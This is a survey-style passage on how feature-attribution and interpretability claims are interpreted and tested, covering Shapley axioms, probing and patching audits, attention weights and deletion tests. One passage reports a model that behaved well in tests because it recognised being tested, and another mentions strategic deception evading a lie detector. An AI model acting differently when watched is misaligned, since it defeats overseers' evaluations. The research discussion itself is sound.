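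*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof, which works by breaking $v$ into simple pieces. Each piece $u$ is 1 if certain words are all present and 0 otherwise. For the sentiment model that reads "not good", the pieces are

$$v = 2u_{\text{good}} - 0.5u_{\text{not}} - 3u_{\text{both}}$$

In the first piece, "not" gets zero by the dummy axiom, so "good" gets 2 by efficiency. In the second, "good" gets zero and "not" gets -0.5 for the same reasons. In the third, each word gets -1.5 by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, each word's final score is the sum of its scores in the three pieces, which is +0.5 for "good" and -2.0 for "not". Every $v$ breaks into such pieces in exactly one way, so no other scores satisfy the axioms.

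Lundberg and Lee claimed that their three properties were enough to single out Shapley values without symmetry. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this is wrong. For example, if a model multiplies three features that are all 1, absent features are (almost always) 0, and the features are added in one fixed order, the last feature gets all the credit. This rule has Lundberg and Lee's three properties, but Shapley values give each feature a third of the credit.

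### What the axioms leave open

The theorem is about $v$, which someone has to construct from the model by deciding what it means to remove a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a property of the model needn't carry over to $v$. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten features. When removing a feature preserved the correlations between features, the other seven still received non-zero scores.

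Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten features identical scores. With noise, no two patients share an exact value, so knowing any one feature identifies the patient and therefore the prediction. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and each comes first equally often. Smoothing the data reduces the problem, but nobody can say how much smoothing is right.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that the scores also depend on which features we count. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0 and both equal 1 for the input being explained. Each gets a score of ½. If we add a third feature, C, that always equals B, and keep the correlations when computing the scores, A's score rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. If B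 is a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, adding the copy makes the model look much less dependent on it, although the predictions are the same.

Breaking the correlations avoids this, but then the model has to run on combinations of feature values that never occur. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two procedures a catch-22. They cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the artificial ones, so SHAP makes them look fair.

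Choosing a single baseline defines what it means to remove a feature, but if features have continuous values, infinitely many methods still satisfy the four axioms. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, and both methods satisfy all four axioms. To single out Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Najmi need another axiom, under which scores must be proportional to the inputs whenever the model depends only on their sum. To single out Shapley values, they need a different axiom, under which a feature's score must not fall as its value rises if the model's output never falls as that value rises.

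Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify as part of what importance means. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, a rule could give dummy features zero and divide the total equally among the other features. For $10x_1 + 0.1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with feature averages of 0, both features would get 5.05, which seems absurd.

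But Shapley values do the same for products. If $f = x_1x_2$, the features are independent with averages of 0, and the input is $(10, 0.1)$, each feature gets a score of ½. Raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%. One could defend the equal split, because replacing either feature with its average would bring the output to 0. But Kumar and colleagues are right that the scores don't show which change would have the larger effect.

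Some ordinary meanings of importance are not additive. Suppose one model outputs 3 with a word and 1 without it, while a second outputs -2 either way. If outputs above 0 count as positive, removing the word changes neither model's decision. If we add the models together, the output is 1 with the word and -1 without it, so removing the word now changes the decision. Anyone who requires additivity has already ruled out "removing this word changes the decision" as the meaning of importance.

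Researchers have also disputed the other axioms. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops symmetry so that a cause can receive credit ahead of its effects. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reviews objections to efficiency and the dummy axiom, along with a rival set of axioms by Verdinelli and Wasserman. The axioms also don't ensure that scores reflect relevance in the logical sense used by Létoffé and colleagues, who call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones, in functions with any number of on-off inputs. The derivation from the axioms is mathematically valid, but it doesn't settle what "importance" means because many people don't accept the axioms.

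### Starting from the simplest models

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose starting from models so simple that people can agree on the scores. Let two features range from 0 to 1, and let the model output 1 if $x_1$ lies in one interval and $x_2$ in another, and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ lies in its interval, its score is the length of $x_2$'s interval, because when that interval is long, the condition on $x_2$ is easy to satisfy and the output depends mostly on $x_1$.

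Sums of such boxes can approximate any continuous model. If scores add up when models do, and don't jump when the model changes slightly, the scores for the boxes determine the scores for every continuous model:

$$s_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, t)\,dt$$

This is the average output when $x_1$ stays fixed and $x_2$ takes every value equally often, which statisticians already called partial dependence. Other scores for the boxes lead to other methods.

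For the model $f = x_1$, the feature $x_2$ always gets a score of ½, although the model ignores it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop the requirement that ignored features get zero because they consider it, like completeness, too restrictive. They keep linearity, which includes the additivity that Kumar and colleagues question. Their approach makes the choice behind a method visible, and the right score for a box may be easier to debate than an abstract axiom. But the approach doesn't determine which choice matches "importance".

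### Names, tests and aims

Some methods are named after the conclusion people draw from them, such as "permutation feature importance" and "layer-wise relevance propagation", so a paper that reports their output seems to have reported importance or relevance. Haufe and colleagues note that the LIME paper never defines which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition. Bordt and colleagues suspect that the word "explanation" also invites comparison with the reasons people give for their own behaviour. These examples show how the vocabulary makes it easy to omit the interpretation step, but they aren't evidence that better names would produce more careful papers.

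Common tests of attribution methods also let researchers skip the interpretation step. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three faulty inferences in such tests. One is to assume that the words people mark as important are the correct answer. This rewards plausible maps, which seem to need no interpretation because readers already have one in mind. But models may not work as people do. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. A faithful map for such a model might give the question little weight, and so score badly against human markings.

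A second problem is that a test that changes the highest-scoring words and measures the effect on the output is itself an attribution method, so methods that resemble it score better. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a sentiment classifier: occlusion; Marg, which averages over likely replacements for each word; and HEDGE, which scores a group of words by replacing all the others with padding. They could make any of the three score best by changing how the test altered the text.

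| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

A paper can report the best result on a benchmark without saying what the method's attribution scores mean. The choice of benchmark then implicitly defines their meaning.

The third trap is to call a method unreliable because its scores change when someone rewords the input without changing the prediction, since the model's reasoning may have changed too. Ju and colleagues trained a model that first selects 20% of the words and then classifies the text from those alone. For 31.8% of sentences, they could change about a tenth of the words and get the same prediction from a selection that shared no words with the original one. This suggests different reasoning, though Jacovi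 and Goldberg warned that a selector can also encode the answer in the positions it marks.

All three traps arise because nobody has correct importance scores to check a method against. Ju and colleagues suspect that a strictly accurate test is a "unicorn" that nobody will ever find. Part of the difficulty is that importance has no agreed definition. Researchers can build artificial data in which they know the answer, but they first have to decide what counts as important. Haufe and colleagues, for instance, count features that are statistically associated with the outcome. Bordt and colleagues draw a comparison with the mean and the median, which nobody would benchmark to find the better summary, because people use them to answer different questions.

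Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often definitions are missing. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. The figures also cover all kinds of explanation, and only 18% of the papers were about feature attribution.

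Broad aims make a definition even harder. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 58.8% named greater trust as a goal of their explanations. Whether to trust a model depends on how accurate it is, how it handles unusual cases and how serious its mistakes are, and no single score captures all of this. Bordt and colleagues doubt that explanations will ever formalise trust. They advise using a narrower statistic directly where one exists, such as a fairness measure.

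A vague aim also makes it hard for a model to fail. Kumar and colleagues describe a meeting where project managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their business intuitions. Other features looked odd, but these didn't count against the model, because a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math" and may reveal things people don't know.

### When a loose notion is enough

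Many people find attribution useful without a precise definition of importance. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, where feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation, 44.1% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. The same share, 44.1%, didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. People with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found that some data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

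Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that research on explanations lacks a clear measure of progress, whereas deep learning had one because its predictions became more accurate. This is their reply to the argument that theory will catch up, since deep learning worked long before anyone could explain why.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no position on the value of explanations and treats them as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation tools. It proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree when applied to them. This may reduce confusion for developers, but it doesn't make the methods' formulas equivalent, so the agreement isn't evidence that the formulas measure importance.

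The practical view is strongest when a score is used only to decide what to test next. Haufe and colleagues mention a case in which attribution helped reveal that an image classifier relied on a watermark. A developer who sees a high score on a watermark can remove it from the images and run the model again. The claim that the model relies on the watermark then rests on that experiment, so it hardly matters what the score meant. If the model turns out not to rely on the watermark, the developer has lost only the time the test took. Kumar and colleagues accept this use of Shapley values, as a qualitative aid to investigations whose conclusions rest on other evidence.

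Low scores are riskier than high ones, even in debugging. Developers follow up on features with high scores and seldom test the rest, so if a method wrongly gives a harmful feature a score near zero, the mistake may go unnoticed.

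## How often do published claims say more than the evidence shows?

Two papers from 2026 tried to count how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. Both examined mechanistic interpretability, a field that attributes a language model's behaviour to its internal parts rather than to words in the input. Researchers in this field also interpret their measurements, for example by concluding from one that "this layer encodes sentiment".

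A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while producing its output. If a probe can separate positive reviews from negative ones using one layer's activations, that layer contains information about sentiment, but the model may not use that information.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activations from that run and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

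A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild another network's activations accurately from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then name each feature after the kind of text that activates it. Several different sets of features can meet the training goal about equally well.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels, using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level covers claims of association, that two things occur together. The second covers claims about intervention, that changing one thing changes another. The third covers counterfactual claims, about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each level requires stronger evidence than the one before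 it.

Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
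| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The change would cause refusal for other prompts |

With $h$ for the layer's activations and $y$ for whether the model refuses, evidence of association means that

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

This can be true even if the layer has no influence on refusal. An earlier layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, and then affect both the probed layer and, by a separate route, the refusal. To rule this out, researchers have to set the activations to some value $\tilde h$ themselves and check whether

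$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$$

An average effect doesn't show what happens on a particular prompt. If the replacement raises the number of refusals from 60 to 80 out of 100, it may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned all 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers. A researcher can check which happened by running the model on each prompt with and without the replacement. Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual claim, such as what the model would have answered without the replacement, also requires deciding what else to hold fixed.

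### 186 claims in 50 papers

To see how well papers' wording matches their methods, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Each claim received two places on the ladder, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. Probing counts as association and activation patching as intervention. Verbs such as "predicts" indicate a claim about association, "mediates" a claim about intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" a counterfactual claim. (A circuit is a set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.)

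| Wording compared with method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level stronger | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels stronger | 23 | 12.4% |

53.5% of the claims went beyond their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. One claim had no score because it rested on conceptual analysis. Most one-level gaps came from papers that ran patching experiments and described the results as "the circuit" or as what a component "encodes". In a typical two-level gap, a paper used "encodes" to describe a probe's result. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

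The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. People defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples that guided it. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found no errors in 84% of them, and most of the errors were about where in the paper the claim appeared.

Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then repeated the classification independently. Joshi and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the 0.6 threshold set in advance. The share of claims judged to say more than their evidence shows ranged from 34% to 66% across models. Claude Opus 4.5 put it at only 42% when working from a fixed prompt instead of in an interactive session.

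The result depends a lot on what "encodes" means. The annotators' instructions treat the word as counterfactual, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. By the checklist, a paper that used a probe and wrote "encodes" would have no gap. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional verbs or the word "the", the overall share fell to 47.0%. The instructions also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

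The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that strong wording is common in these papers, but the 53.5% is not a precise rate, and it doesn't measure how many findings are wrong. For example, one of the papers whose claims went beyond their evidence claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, but several groups have replicated its findings.

### Unstated assumptions

A causal claim also depends on assumptions about the experiment. If patching a component opens a route through the network that is usually inactive, the result doesn't support the claim that the model normally uses that component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether papers state such assumptions, as economists commonly do when they make causal claims.

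Of the ten papers in the first sample, six discussed these assumptions in part, four didn't state them, and none had a section devoted to them. Five papers treated a validation measure, such as how much the output changes after a patch, as support for a causal claim, and another three did so in part. The only two that clearly separated validation from the causal claim were criticisms of existing methods.

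Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, to cover different methods and well-known work, so the sample can show that the omission occurs in prominent papers but not how common it is. Only one person coded the papers.

Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers in a second sample had a section on assumptions. This result adds almost nothing to the first one, because the two coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the body of a paper contains such a section. The abstracts are better evidence about how papers present their validation measures. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated such a measure as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

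Those disagreements were frequent. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it relied on a validation measure. Kappa was somewhat higher for the type of causal claim (0.56) and for whether the paper tested that claim (0.52).

### A direction the model doesn't use

A patch can succeed even when the model doesn't normally use the thing that researchers patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three internal numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and then computes

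$$\text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

For an input of 1, the internal numbers are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. For an input of 3, they are $(3, 0, 3)$ and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum $h_1 + h_2$ carries the input to the output. Patching this sum from the second run into the first adds 1 to each of the two numbers, which raises the sum from 1 to 3. The internal numbers become $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as for an input of 3.

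The network normally uses only $h_3$, even though the patch seems to confirm the suspicion. $h_1$ never affects the output, and $h_2$ is always 0 without the patch. $h_1$ differs between the inputs, and the patch moved that difference into $h_2$, which affects the output when it isn't 0.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary". They found a direction (a weighted combination of activations) that encodes which name came first, in a layer that contributes little to this task, according to earlier work by Wang and others. Patching the direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. But patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by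 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching what remained reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

This result also corrected a common interpretation of experiments that edited facts in a language model by changing a layer's weights. Researchers had taken a successful edit as evidence that the layer stored the fact. Hase and others then found that edits also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. Makelov and colleagues explain that such an edit is roughly equivalent to changing the activations along one direction, and that it can work by opening a route the model doesn't normally use.

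Lin and Liu cite the GPT-2 case as a problem that Wang and others could have addressed by stating their assumptions. However, Makelov and colleagues relied on Wang and others' study to identify which parts of the model matter. Their result casts doubt on conclusions from patching single directions, not on the circuit that Wang and others described. They also found a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that passed the same checks, so patching can support a claim about what a model uses if researchers rule out this illusion.

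### Explanations of random networks

Researchers can check an explanation by applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs.

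The paper repeats a typical probing experiment on BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted the sentiment much better than guessing, but none of the layers did significantly better than 100 copies of the network with random weights. A random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, which can be enough for a probe to predict sentiment. The results still support the claim that sentiment can be read from BERT's layers, but the probes' accuracy is no evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

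Other claims had better support. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, as did probes for the locations of places on another model's final layers. The comparison therefore separates what training added from what was already in the input.

A claim to have found "the" circuit also needs evidence against alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a series of logical operations in about 536 ways on average. The counts from such a small network don't carry over to language models, but they show that perfect performance by one circuit doesn't rule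 out others.

### Does the exact claim matter if the method works?

Some researchers reply that an explanation needs to be useful, not unique or exactly right. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others defended their patching method against Makelov's criticism partly by arguing that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) develop this view into a research strategy. Their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal such as detecting deception.

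One of their examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. It showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but this was because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. This result was useful even if the direction was not exactly how the model represented being tested.

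Practical tasks can also expose mistakes that a field's own measures miss. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, largely trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team had expected probes based on autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but tests showed that this was mostly false.

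Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, describing a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and so could get a perfect benchmark score while missing strategic deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a practical benchmark can produce false findings if nobody compares the result with a suitable control or reports its uncertainty.

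The two sides disagree more about how much needs to be claimed than about what an experiment shows. "Subtracting this direction raised misaligned behaviour to 8% in these tests" describes the result of an intervention, and the experiment supports it. "The model behaves worse when it doesn't know it is being tested" also assumes that the subtraction changed the model's awareness of being tested and nothing else that affects its behaviour. Someone who wants to use the result to predict how the model will behave after release needs this stronger claim. The pragmatic reply is therefore a good reason to make modest claims, but not strong ones.

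### From components back to words

Both audits sampled papers about the inside of models, so their percentages can't serve as estimates for papers about heat maps. Some of the errors do carry over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Adebayo and others in which heat maps for images remained visually plausible after the model's weights had been randomised. Joshi and colleagues also discuss the step from a high score on one input to a claim about how the model behaves in general. For the general claim, they would average the effect of removing the part over many inputs,

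$$E\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

and check whether the result changes with the baseline or the way of removing it.

The ladder fits input attribution less well. Joshi and colleagues class both gradients and occlusion as evidence of association, but occlusion changes the input and runs the model again, which makes it an intervention by their definition. For a single text, it even provides counterfactual evidence, since it shows what the output would have been without a given word. An occlusion score usually misleads when someone applies it to other texts or other kinds of change.

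An audit that compared only levels of the ladder would miss many such errors. A paper on the "not good" example might wrongly infer from the positive Shapley value of "good" that removing the word would lower the output. The audit would record no gap, because the value and the claim both concern how the model responds to altered texts. The word "important" is another problem, because it could belong to any of the three levels. Annotators would have to decide what each paper meant by it before they could count overstatements about heat maps.

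## How can the interpretation step be stated and tested?

Nobody can check an interpretation that its author hasn't written down. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, propose a form for writing it down. They treat an explanation as evidence combined with an interpretation. Evidence is objective information taken from the model, such as its gradients or outputs. An interpretation is a function $g$ that gives the evidence a meaning. For evidence $e$ about a model $M$ that turned an input $x$ into a prediction $\hat y$, the explanation is

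$$E = g(e, x, \hat y, M)$$

In the earlier film review example, the measured drop in the output when "great" is deleted is evidence. "The model relies on 'great'" is an explanation, and it depends on the interpretation that a model relies on a word if deleting the word lowers the output. In this framework, faithfulness is a property of the interpretation, because evidence has no meaning by itself.

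Rizzo and colleagues compare an interpretation to a scientific hypothesis. It should be testable and define what the experimenter changes and measures. "This word was important" defines neither, but it could be restated as "deleting this word lowers the positive probability by at least 0.2." *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a falsifiable claim needs clear criteria for success or failure and predictable effects. Claims about the inside of models often don't meet this standard, because the same intervention doesn't reliably have the same effect on similar inputs.

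Rizzo and colleagues also try to measure how much of a model a piece of evidence can explain, which they call its explanatory potential. For attention weights, this is the number of parameters in the attention layer divided by the number in the whole model. Parameter counts are a poor measure of this. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and 10,000 of them belong to an attention layer that all information has to pass through. The explanatory potential of that layer's attention weights is only 1%, and adding a million parameters that never affect the output would halve it.

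For SHAP, Rizzo and colleagues count predictions instead of parameters, dividing the number used by the number possible near the input. A 20-word text has about a million subsets of words, so 2,000 runs of the model would give a potential of 0.2%. With continuous features, the number of possible inputs is infinite and the potential is zero. These ratios aren't comparable, yet they suggest using them as weights when adding up the faithfulness of an explanation's parts. The distinction between evidence and interpretation doesn't depend on this measure.

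### Attention weights

Attention weights are exact evidence with a disputed interpretation. In a simple attention model, the network represents each word by a vector $h_i$, gives it a positive weight $a_i$, and passes on the weighted sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

The weights sum to 1, and anyone with access to the model can read them off. Many researchers interpreted a word's weight as its importance to the output.

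A word with a larger weight doesn't necessarily contribute more to the output. Suppose two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the final layer turns their vectors into values of 0 and 10 before weighting. The output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and all of it comes from the word with the smaller weight. In most networks, a word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on a position isn't only a weight on the word there.

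In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against the interpretation after finding that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that the answer depends on what one expects from an explanation, and that a fair test must account for the rest of the model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that the studies in this debate used different, sometimes conflicting criteria. Rizzo and colleagues considered the interpretation disproved. Sarpong and Commey call the debate unsettled, but they think it has made clear that attention shows at best which words a model attends to, not why they matter for the prediction.

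Some newer methods keep the evidence and change the interpretation. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes a method, AT2, that learns how far to rely on each head. If $A_{h,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to part $i$ of the input, the score is

$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_{h,i}$$

AT2 removes random parts of many training texts and chooses the coefficients $\theta_h$ that best predict how the probability of the generated text changes. It can then score a new text without removing anything. A plain average over heads was quite inaccurate in some cases. AT2 did about as well as methods that remove parts of every text they explain, and ran several times faster. AT2's scores are interpreted as predictions of the effect of removal. The researchers test this by removing further random sets of parts and checking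 whether the sum of the remaining parts' scores rises and falls with the measured probability.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image, with 1,152 attention weights per region for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. The method learns only from cases the model answered correctly, so a developer who wanted to explain the model's mistakes would first have to test the method on mistakes.

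### A checklist for the evidence

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026 for methods that divide a prediction among its features. The table lists each item and why it matters to readers.

| What authors report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output explained | A word can raise a class's raw output without raising its probability |
| 2. The features, and how the display treats their scores | A map of absolute values hides which words counted against the prediction |
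| 3. The baseline | The score compares the input with this reference |
| 4. How the method fills in absent features | This can decide whether a feature the model ignores gets credit |
| 5. The path or sampling strategy | Different paths can divide interactions differently |
| 6. The axioms the method satisfies | Without completeness, a score isn't a share of the change in output |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and number of samples | A gap between two scores may be sampling noise |
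| 8. A comparison with a randomised model or randomised labels | Scores that stay the same don't depend on what the model learned |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | The ranking may fail a deletion test or change with tiny changes to the input |
| 10. Known failure modes that apply | Correlated features, for example, limit what the scores support |

Items 1 to 6 determine what a score means, and the rest help a reader judge how much to rely on it. For text generation, Nguyen's Attribution Contract adds choices such as which generated words stay fixed.

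Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a one-paragraph report on a credit-risk model. They state that the scores explain the probability of default, that the features are 14 columns of a table, and that the baseline is a sample of 1,000 records. They also warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect.

None of the ten items in Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the claim that researchers draw from the scores. Researchers could complete the checklist and still conclude that an applicant with a negative score for income should earn more. The checklist makes the evidence reproducible but leaves the interpretation step unstated. An eleventh item could require researchers to state the claim in a testable form, specifying the change, the measured outcome and the inputs the claim covers. The checklist is a proposal,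 and the field hasn't adopted it as a standard.

### What can each test support?

Researchers test attribution methods and claims in several ways, and a pass supports something different in each case.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion | Removes or adds parts in the order of their scores and measures the output | The ranking puts parts with large effects first, for this way of removing them |
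| Planted feature | Trains a model that has to use a known feature and checks whether the scores reveal it | The method can find this kind of feature in this kind of model |
| Direct behavioural test | Makes the change that the claim describes and runs the model | The claim itself, for the inputs and the change tested |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A good result in one row of the table therefore can't substitute for a result in another.

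### Deletion and insertion

Let $x_{-l}$ be a text without its $l$ highest-scoring words, and $x_{+l}$ a text that contains only those words. For a text of $L$ words, Zhou and Shah define the two tests as

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\bigr] \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\bigr]$$

A good ranking has a high deletion value, because the output falls quickly, and a low insertion value, because a few words restore it. Both values depend only on the order of the scores, so a good result does not support claims about the size of a word's effect.

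A method can also be designed to maximise its scores on the tests, but good scores on those tests are then not independent evidence for the method. Zhou and Shah do this by searching for the best ranking of words, building it one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. For a sentiment classifier, the deletion value minus the insertion value was 0.720 for this search and 0.649 for LIME, the best of the existing methods. The search was also slightly faster than LIME and did well on most other tests. It kept its lead on the deletion test when Zhou and Shah shuffled its ranking with random noise, so it had not simply found quirks of the model.

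In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) regard such optimisation as a virtue. They train a network to produce the pixel ranking that scores best on insertion, reasoning that if the curves define faithfulness, the principled course is to optimise them. As the title suggests, their argument depends on accepting that definition.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, give a reason to doubt it. They also optimised the insertion score directly and reached 0.849 for a standard image classifier, compared with 0.566 for the best established method (higher is better). They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the classifier's original prediction. The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while the other methods in the main comparison kept between 38% and 46%. The pixels selected by the optimised maps were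 therefore producing the right answer largely through channels that the network hadn't used for the original image. Makelov and colleagues found something similar when they patched single directions.

Zhang and McMillan also ran the optimisation on completely black images, and convolutional networks then predicted the requested class in 93% to 100% of cases. The rate fell to at most 0.1% when they blocked optimisation steps that moved the network's activations away from their original values. All these experiments used images, where an optimiser can fade each pixel by any amount. An optimiser that can only delete whole words has much less freedom to force predictions this way, which may be why Zhou and Shah found little sign of it.

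Ju and colleagues showed that which method wins can depend on how words are removed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this happens even for linear models. For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ has the larger effect. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 on average for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ has the larger effect. Methods that account for the feature's value, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion, do best on the deletion test when features are set to zero, while the plain gradient does best when noise is added. In a deep image classifier, the deletion-test ranking of more than 15 methods also changed with the choice of replacement.

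*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses another source of unfairness, in tests on models that write text. Attribution methods spread their scores differently, so the same procedure can remove more information for one method than for another. The paper proposes tests that correct for the expected information loss under each method.

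### Planted features

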